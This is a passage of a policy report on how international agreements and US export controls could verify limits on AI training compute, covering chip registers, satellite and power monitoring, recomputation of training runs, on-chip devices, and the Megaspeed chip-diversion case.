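Inspectors with access to a company's books and buildings could do better, but they might still find a discrepancy they could not explain. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China. A treaty inspector would have to ask the owner where the other 50,000 were.

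Customs data offer another check because two governments record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. However, trade figures record the value of shipments, not the number of chips, and they miss chips a country makes for itself.

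### Looking for large sites from outside

A large data centre stands out on satellite images mainly because of its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the building has no distinctive exterior features. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 MW are mostly detectable and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

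The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin, because it comes from a single open study in which Joshua Clymer (2025) built a classifier to recognise data centres. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites of 1,000.

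The 10 MW figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out much larger secret sites. They think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but say that deliberate hiding needs more study.

Electricity records can provide a second clue. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. But a steady 10 MW load could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. Smaller sites are harder to pick out, since 100 kW is enough for about 100 H100s and millions of customers in the United States use a comparable amount. Power data can therefore suggest where to look, but someone has to visit to find out what is using the electricity. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification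 methods for international AI agreements*, see particular promise in infrared images, because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. Factories give off heat too, so someone would usually have to visit to confirm what an infrared image shows.

These methods work much better for a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP than for the 16-chip limit, because satellites can reliably find only sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 600 times that limit. An undeclared site with 5,000 H100s could also finish a run forbidden under the draft by Scher and colleagues within a week, while staying below the size that Clymer's classifier detected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training would make large sites even less important.

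### Combining the methods

| Method | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | What the host must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking serial numbers | Listed chips that are absent | Chips that were never listed | Entry to the site |
| Production and sales records | Chips that left the factory but appear on no register | Where a chip went after an unrecorded resale | Little, if the makers are abroad |
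| Customs data | Large mismatches in trade | Chips made and used in one country | Nothing, if trading partners share their data |
| Satellite images | Most sites above about 10 MW | Small sites, or what the chips are doing | Nothing |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Whether the load comes from AI chips | Access to utility data |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared sites of any size | Anything that no witness reports | Private contact with staff |
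| Visits to suspected sites | Whether a building contains chips | Sites that nobody suspects | Entry at short notice |

Whistleblowers are the only source in the table that could reveal a small undeclared site directly. Wasil and colleagues point to the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three informants later shared $83 million for exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch, which settled the case for $415 million in 2016. But the law protected those informants. A government running a secret project could stop its employees from contacting foreign inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who could report them.

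Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, because these are the easiest to find and could break the limit soonest. They base their timetable on how long a cluster would need for a forbidden run, which they estimate using their own assumptions about chip speed.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
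| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline covers every cluster up to the next size, although larger clusters can finish a run sooner. A cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents has until day 10 to register but could finish a forbidden run in just over two days. Even for a cluster of 1,000, a two-day delay in the search would use up the whole margin. Scher and colleagues want governments to start monitoring the locations of their own clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. That would close the gap for a government watching its own companies, but the other side would have to rely on voluntary disclosure and its own intelligence until its inspectors got in.

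## Monitoring what declared data centres do

A hall of 10,000 chips looks much the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Once inspectors have counted the chips, they still need to find out what the chips have been doing. Scher and Thiergart describe an approach called compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips did, inspectors check the log, and the operator then has to show that too little time is left over for a violation:

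*unexplained chip-days = chips × days − chip-days of verified work − chip-days verified as idle*

How much computing time inspectors can leave unexplained depends on the threshold. A site with 10,000 H100s supplies 300,000 chip-days in a month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 29,000, so inspectors enforcing a ban at that level would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the site's chip-days. At a site with 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for 99 per cent. Unexplained time also adds up from month to month. At the smaller site, a method with a 5 per cent margin of error would leave enough unexplained time for a forbidden run within two months. Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, that would take about 160 years.

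### Inspectors, seals and cameras

Inspectors stationed at a site can confirm that the chips are still there, that nobody has added servers or cables, and that the monitoring equipment is intact. Seals show whether somebody has opened a rack, and cameras cover the hours when no inspector is present. Data centres already use security cameras, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND and others. The paper proposes borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, including visits during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

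All of this could start with existing equipment, but none of it shows which program a chip is running. It also requires the host to cooperate more often than any other method does, because people have to go in and out. They would inevitably see the site's layout and equipment, although Baker and colleagues consider this much less sensitive than the models themselves.

The main obstacle is institutional. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. It rates the feasibility of detailed hardware inventories as low because no international body has the authority to demand them.

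### Measuring power, heat and network traffic

During training, chips repeat the same cycle of calculation and data exchange for weeks, while the load from inference rises and falls with customers' requests. A meter on the power supply can detect the difference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Patel and colleagues found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference in Microsoft's cloud data centres.

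A systematic difference does not make every reading reliable. If a method were wrong 3 per cent of the time, it would mislabel about 300 chips at a site with 10,000. Repeated readings would average out random errors but not errors that the operator causes deliberately, so tests with disguised workloads are more informative. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a test with 93 training workloads, 59 of which imitated inference or non-AI work. The test used telemetry, the routine measurements that a chip reports about itself. Collecting telemetry does not slow the chip, but inspectors have to trust that the measurements from the host's own chip are accurate.

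Separate sensors avoid that problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing into an H200, the successor to Nvidia's H100, with purpose-built hardware. Its recordings include training episodes hidden inside declared inference. A full data centre with a hostile operator would be a much harder test than a single chip.

Baker and colleagues consider labels such as "training" or "inference" too coarse, because a treaty may permit some training and forbid the rest. They would instead use sensors for compute accounting, in which inspectors calculate how long the declared work should take and how much power it should need. Inspectors would then look for work that runs suspiciously slowly, chips that draw too much power, or a pattern of power use that does not fit the declaration. The calculation is never exact. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain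 Covert Compute?* (2026), how much undeclared work a power reading leaves room for depends on what else inspectors know, such as the precision of the arithmetic and how fast the chips were running.

The host would have to let inspectors install the sensors and check them for tampering. Using one sensor per chip gives the smallest errors but would require millions of them worldwide. Using one per rack is cheaper but less accurate.

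### Limiting the links between chips

Training and inference also differ in how much data the chips exchange. After each training step, chips working on the same model have to combine their gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, a full set of gradients is 200 gigabytes. Inference on text sends out far less. If 128 chips each produce 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, their combined output is about one megabyte a second. At that rate, sending one set of gradients out of the group would take more than two days, and a training run has thousands of steps or more.

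Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only a slow connection to everything else. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. The host would have to give inspectors physical access to the cabling but would not have to show them any code, so the method reveals very little about the operator's business.

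However, each group can still train a model by itself. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, or three months under the faster assumptions that Scher and colleagues use. Reaching a ban threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same group centuries. Bandwidth limits therefore work much better with a high threshold than a low one, and they will weaken if developers learn to train with less communication.

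### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Inspectors can learn little from sensors and bandwidth limits about what an operator has trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for them to find out without being given the model, and much of the later work builds on it.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights. In the scheme's first step, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the work at random moments and copy that part to the operator's own storage. It would also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and save it where the operator cannot rewrite it. The timing has to be random so that the operator cannot prepare for it.

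The operator meanwhile keeps a record of every training run, including the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first the operator gives inspectors only hashes of the record, which reveal nothing about its contents but prevent the operator from changing the record later.

Inspectors then choose chips at random. They compare each serial number with the register, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the operator must produce the matching snapshot and the record of the run it came from. A host that does not want foreigners in its data centres could send the servers to a neutral site for inspection.

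The last step is to test whether the record is genuine. Repeating the entire run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors repeat only short segments of it. They do this in a trusted cluster, a small set of isolated chips that both sides have checked. Starting from one checkpoint, *W*ᵢ, they carry out the next *k* steps with the recorded data and compare their result, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ, with the next checkpoint in the record. They accept the segment if

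*‖W*ᵢ₊ₖ *− W*′ᵢ₊ₖ*‖ < ε*

where *ε* is a small tolerance for differences between machines. The same cluster can then check the rules themselves, for example by adding up the compute used or running agreed tests on the model. Inspectors learn the results but never see the data or the weights.

The number of chips they have to inspect depends on how many carry evidence. Suppose a forbidden run uses *K* of an operator's *N* chips and lasts for the *t* days between two inspections, and that each chip saves an average of *f* snapshots a day. Shavit's formula then reduces to

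*n = log b / log(1 − q)*, with *q = (K/N)(1 − e^(−ft))*

where *q* is the share of chips holding an incriminating snapshot, *b* the accepted chance of missing all of them, and *n* the number to inspect. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days needs at least 3,860 H100s. If the operator owns 100,000 and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 3.7 per cent of them hold evidence, and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding some by checking 62 chips a month. At 10²⁴ FLOP the run needs a tenth as many chips, and inspectors have to check about 630. The guarantee covers runs that reach twice the threshold, because snapshots from before the crossing prove nothing.

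Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which together have about one and a half times the computing capacity that Epoch AI now counts. By the same formula, enforcing a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1,500 inspectors for today's capacity. Finding a run up to 30 days after it ends also gives no warning. Shavit suggests looking for runs at a fraction of the real threshold and inspecting continuously, which would require checking still more chips.

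The test of the record is the least secure part of the scheme. Shavit adapted it from a technique for proving who trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool early versions of that technique. A government has more to gain from cheating than a company disputing who owns a model, and might spend more on a false record than on the training itself. One defence is to make the operator commit to its data and settings before the run begins, when nobody knows what the snapshots will contain. This is hard to extend to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data do not exist beforehand. Shavit left a provably secure test as an open problem.

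Coverage also has gaps, since many older chips lack the necessary security features. AI chips are used for other work too, such as climate modelling, and Shavit would exempt some of these chips from logging until inspectors can reliably recognise large-scale training.

### What has changed since 2023

One difficulty Shavit identified is that two repetitions of the same training run gradually diverge, because chips do not always round numbers in the same way. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat could exploit. For inference, researchers have largely removed this obstacle. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact output of language models on four Nvidia chips from different generations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports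 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes calculations in one of its leading models exactly repeatable.

Repeating part of a training run to check it has also moved from proposal to working software, although for customers rather than governments. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a method for checking a company that adapts a model for a client. The company seals its records, and the auditor uses them to choose which intervals of training to repeat. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides training and inference into blocks that a client can recompute independently inside secure hardware. These tools show that the basic operation works, but a company that wants to keep its customers is a much weaker opponent than a state hiding a weapons programme, and adapting a model is a smaller job than training one from scratch.

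Zero-knowledge proofs, an alternative to recomputation, would let an operator prove that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the contents, but they are still far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that one 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. Recomputation is therefore still the practical choice, and it needs a trusted cluster. To repeat 1 per cent of the work at a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors would need about 100 chips of the same speed.

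### Devices on the chip, beside it and at the gate

Monitoring features inside the chip would give inspectors the most direct view. Baker and colleagues would rely on secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software could then sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data they keep hidden from each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

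Existing versions are probably not secure enough for a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in Intel and AMD's versions alone. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A foreign inspector also has to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it.

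A separate device may be easier to secure. In one design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots, compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. That time has now passed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of 20 mechanisms, still listed FlexHEG as needing research and development, along with on-chip metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches. The mechanisms closest to use were mostly suited to ordinary regulation.

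Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring traffic at the boundary of the data centre. Their gateway would sit on every cable between the chips and the outside world, compute hashes of all the traffic, and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator kept the traffic. Inspectors could later pick a hash and require the operator to show, in a trusted facility, that the traffic behind it came from declared work. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing this.

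Neither government would have to trust the other's electronics. An optical splitter gives each side its own copy of the signal, so the host can confirm that only hashes go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the hashes are correct. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs.

The gateway is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out of the building, but it does not directly prevent the work. It depends on inspectors making sure that no other cable or transmitter exists, and on being able to reproduce the model's output exactly. The designers estimate that without exact reproduction, a site with 200,000 chips could in the worst case still leak a large model in under three days. So far they have simulated parts of the system in software. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers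 for a few months.

### Switching the chips off

Where no method gives enough assurance, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the chips to be shut down, with inspectors or approved devices continually checking that they stay off. This is technically the simplest claim to verify. Any substantial power use is suspicious, so inspectors do not have to interpret its pattern, and they learn nothing about the operator's software. Meters, visits and seals on the power connections would be enough, using existing equipment.

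If a data centre is shut down because its host does not allow enough supervision, the host loses the use of its chips. Scher and colleagues see this as an incentive to allow supervision, since the country can then keep its AI services running. A government with thousands of businesses depending on those services may well prefer to admit inspectors. But a government with enough chips elsewhere could accept the shutdown of one site to keep its contents secret, and shutting down a site does not reveal what its chips did before.

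### Two designs for a complete system

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that declared work is what the operator says it is, that this work obeys the rules, that declared data centres do no other work, and that no undeclared data centres exist. Anyone who cheats will exploit the task inspectors do worst, so excellent sensors cannot make up for a poor search for hidden sites.

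Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features on chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They say each layer should eventually be able to cover all four tasks by itself. The last three could start soonest. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. AI may reduce the number of people such projects need, however. Baker and colleagues expect operators could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

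Redundancy helps only if the layers fail for different reasons. If each of six layers independently missed half of all violations, only one violation in 64 would escape all six. But inspectors must install and check the taps and sensors, and they need private access to staff for interviews. A host that keeps inspectors out weakens all of these layers at once, and intelligence is the only layer that does not depend on the host's cooperation.

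The design is also meant to detect large violations, those that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would deliver about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Baker and colleagues accept that most of their layers could miss smaller uses.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a scheme with two main components. Governments would install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres, and they would create a shared data centre, verified by both sides, where they could check each other's computations without exposing secrets. Hardware that does only one job is easier to examine than an AI chip, and the shared data centre would serve as a larger version of Shavit's trusted cluster. In Baker and colleagues'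 version of such a cluster, the inspecting side supplies and secures the chips while the host controls what information leaves the building.

Harack and colleagues assume that training spread over many small sites works almost as well as training at one large site, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the treaty has to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies. Under these deliberately difficult conditions, they judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term because they think physical access can often replace missing technology. If both are right, a treaty signed soon would depend heavily on inspectors, and delays in admitting them would do the most damage in its early years.

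### What still works when inspectors are kept out

| Method | What else it reveals | State of development | If the host keeps inspectors out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | Layout and equipment | Equipment exists | Visits stop, but seals and cameras can preserve evidence |
| Power and heat sensors | How busy the site is | Power readings tested on a single chip | Readings may continue, but nobody can check the sensors |
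| Bandwidth limits | Very little | Proposed | The limits remain until somebody changes the cables |
| Repeating samples of work | Nothing, if the trusted cluster is secure | Used in research on commercial audits | Checks stop unless the host sends records or chips elsewhere |
| Features on the chip | Little, if the security holds | Basic versions on sale, treaty versions need research | Logging continues, but nobody can look for tampering |
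| Device beside the chip | Little, if the security holds | Needs research | It continues until somebody defeats the enclosure |
| Gateway that hashes traffic | Volume and timing of traffic | Simulated in software | Hashes still arrive until the host cuts the link |
| Verified shutdown | Nothing about the work | Possible with existing equipment | Chips could restart without anyone seeing it |

Most devices keep recording after inspectors leave, so inspectors who get access later can still establish what happened. This evidence is useful for proving a violation, but at a large site it may come too late to stop one. Inspectors notice immediately when a remote link is interrupted, whereas they may not find out that a camera has failed until their next visit.

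Periodic licences for chips would shift the losses from a delay onto the host. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a signed confirmation that their owner is complying. If the host kept inspectors out, the licences would expire and its data centres would lose most of their value, giving it a reason to end the dispute quickly. However, whoever issues the licences could also use them to cripple a rival's economy. Requiring several parties to approve any refusal would reduce that risk. The host could instead issue its own licences while inspectors watch, but then it would lose nothing by delaying them. Both versions need chips that can resist tampering by a government, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that still require research.

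## Checking compute restrictions already in force: United States export controls

If a government delays a check under US export controls, its companies can lose access to American goods. These controls are the only large restrictions on compute that any government now verifies. China never agreed to them, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs them, has no treaty right to enter a Chinese data centre. BIS relies on checks inside the United States, company reports, and the visits that Beijing allows.

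### Licences, customer checks and end-use checks

A licence is the US government's permission for a particular export. An American company that wants to sell advanced chips to a Chinese buyer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application with other departments. In its guidance, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still need a licence for deliveries outside China if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China.

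In the customer check, often called "know your customer", the seller searches company records to find out who owns the buyer and whether the stated use fits the buyer's business. According to Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, this can expose a front company before a sale but cannot monitor the chips afterwards.

Officials perform the end-use check, usually by visiting. In a pre-licence check they look at whether the buyer is genuine, and in a post-shipment verification they look at whether the goods arrived and are being used properly. American officials have no authority to inspect anything abroad, so the host government has to agree to the visit and help arrange it. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's Ministry of Commerce routinely "constrained" these checks and sometimes allowed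 only half a day for one.

Half a day is a short time to check a large delivery. If an official needs two minutes to find a chip and read its serial number, she can check 120 chips in four hours. By the sampling formula for chip registers, she would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss only if at least 2.5 per cent of the chips were missing, which is about 250 in a shipment of 10,000.

Problems within BIS, as well as host governments, hinder checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) examined end-use checks under the controls on Russia and Belarus and found weaknesses in how BIS selected high-risk shipments, recorded results and completed action against suspected violators. Avellar adds that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and that the $450 million the administration has requested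 for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

### The 2022 deadline for delayed checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains that the bureau may list a company if a check fails because officials cannot find the company, the host government does not arrange the visit, or the buyer cannot produce the goods. Exporters shipping to a listed company cannot use licence exceptions, which let some goods go abroad without a licence. They must also get a signed statement from the company before shipping goods that need no licence. The Entity List is harsher, because it requires a licence for whatever goods the company's entry specifies.

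On 7 October 2022 BIS set a timetable for cases in which the host government holds up a check. If a check has not taken place 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts moving the company onto the Unverified List, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022). After another 60 days without a check, the company faces being added to the Entity List. Matthew Axelrod, then the top export enforcement official, described the second step as a response to a delay that was "extreme enough", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022).

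The 60-day periods come from a policy memorandum. The regulation refers only to a "sustained lack of cooperation" by the host government, so BIS is free to wait longer.

Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* points out that the restrictions escalate whether the company or its government caused the failure, so a company can suffer without doing anything wrong. BIS justifies this by saying that without a check, it cannot rule out that the company is passing goods on. The policy also gives a company that wants American goods a reason to press its ministry to admit the officials.

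BIS added 31 Chinese companies and institutes to the Unverified List that day, including Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory. It removed nine others, including Wuxi Biologics, because it had verified them. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, the second 60-day period began immediately for parties already on the list, so it ended on 6 December.

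*US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* reports that BIS later removed another 27 entities after verifying them. This was a small-scale exchange of access for easier trade, which a company regained once officials had completed their check. The first nine removals are not evidence that the deadline worked, because BIS announced them on the day the policy began. The other 27 are better evidence, although the host governments may have had other reasons for allowing those visits.

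It is much easier for a company to get off the Unverified List, the first stage, than off the Entity List, the second. A single BIS official can remove a company from the Unverified List once it proves that it is genuine. A committee of several departments decides who is on the Entity List, and it can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. If a government admits officials only after day 120, its companies may therefore stay listed for some time, which weakens its incentive to admit them once that deadline has passed.

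A 120-day limit may deter a company from reselling machine parts, but it is far too long for enforcing a low compute threshold. In that time, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 40 times the compute limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, though only 4 per cent of a 10²⁷ FLOP limit.

### Conditions for selling the H200 to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse any licence to send chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. Since 15 January, it has considered such applications case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Applicants have to meet several conditions, some of which are easier for American officials to check than others.

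| Condition | Evidence BIS receives | Where officials can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips no faster than the licence allows | Certificate from an independent laboratory | In the United States |
| China's share at most half of what US customers have received | Exporter's shipment figures | In the United States |
| No military use | Exporter's confirmation | Mostly in China |
| Screening of remote users | Buyer's description of its procedures, and a list of users in eight countries | Mostly in China |
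| Physical security of the site | Exporter's description | In China |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. Before the chips leave the country, it chooses and tests a sample from each shipment. BIS needs no Chinese consent for this, but the test shows only what the chips can do. Officials would still have to arrange an end-use check to find out whether a data centre in China is as secure as its owner claims.

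The 50 per cent cap applies to each product's total computing power, counted from its first American sale to the date of the application. The amount China can buy therefore rises with American sales. If US customers had received a million H200s, for example, China could buy 500,000, which on the usual assumptions would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 58 days. The cap preserves an American lead but sets no fixed limit on China's compute.

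President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee for the US government, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. His administration argued that the sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from working harder to catch up with American chip designers. Critics from both parties feared that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces.

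### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. An October 2023 rule barred exporting chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon buying large numbers of American chips (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, The National Law Review, 2026).

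The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a rule against this practice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on public display on 16 November 2026. According to its text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which was on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reported instead that it took effect immediately.

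An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a company from China, or another country under an American arms embargo, with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

*TPP = speed × bit length*

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. A Chinese customer just below the threshold could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days.

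BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share resources, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between them. The rule also covers chips already in place. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought the chips for somebody else. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media.

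Companies do most of the checking. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that BIS will otherwise presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use, so a refusal to answer has a consequence even if no one has proved what the data centre was doing.

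The rule also puts pressure on host governments. Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that most exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence. The Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

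Lawyers who advise the industry question whether BIS has the authority to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend them. BIS now also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* criticises this as a retroactive ban on business that had appeared lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable". Companies that disclose their Chinese customers in a licence application may therefore be providing evidence against themselves, which could make them less candid.

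### Megaspeed: a check without a quick answer

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the unexplained gap of about 50,000 chips, shows how slowly an investigation can move even when officials gain access. The company began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and took its current name in March 2023. It has since bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia, according to trade records cited in Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. It builds data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out their computing power, including to Chinese companies.

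The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, BIS officials and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed the next month and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

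Even so, Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed.

Under the 2022 policy, a company whose government blocks a check can be added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, after about four months. Megaspeed's host government helped with the check, and the company stayed off the list for another 17 months. The department added it on 23 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

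US diplomacy with China may have caused part of this delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. The Korea Times reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, an inspecting government delayed its response to protect negotiations, even though its officials already had access.

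The case remains unresolved, and by mid-November the authorities had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed. The company says that it takes its obligations seriously and has cooperated with BIS inspections. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, it has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips but has not disclosed how many it owns. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country. Beijing said American suspicions that a former Megaspeed executive was working for Chinese intelligence were "groundless".

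### Checking a chip's location from a distance

The Korea Times reports that Senate proposals would require the Commerce Department to track AI chips after export, while other bills would let Congress review chip licences for China or press allies to match American restrictions. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

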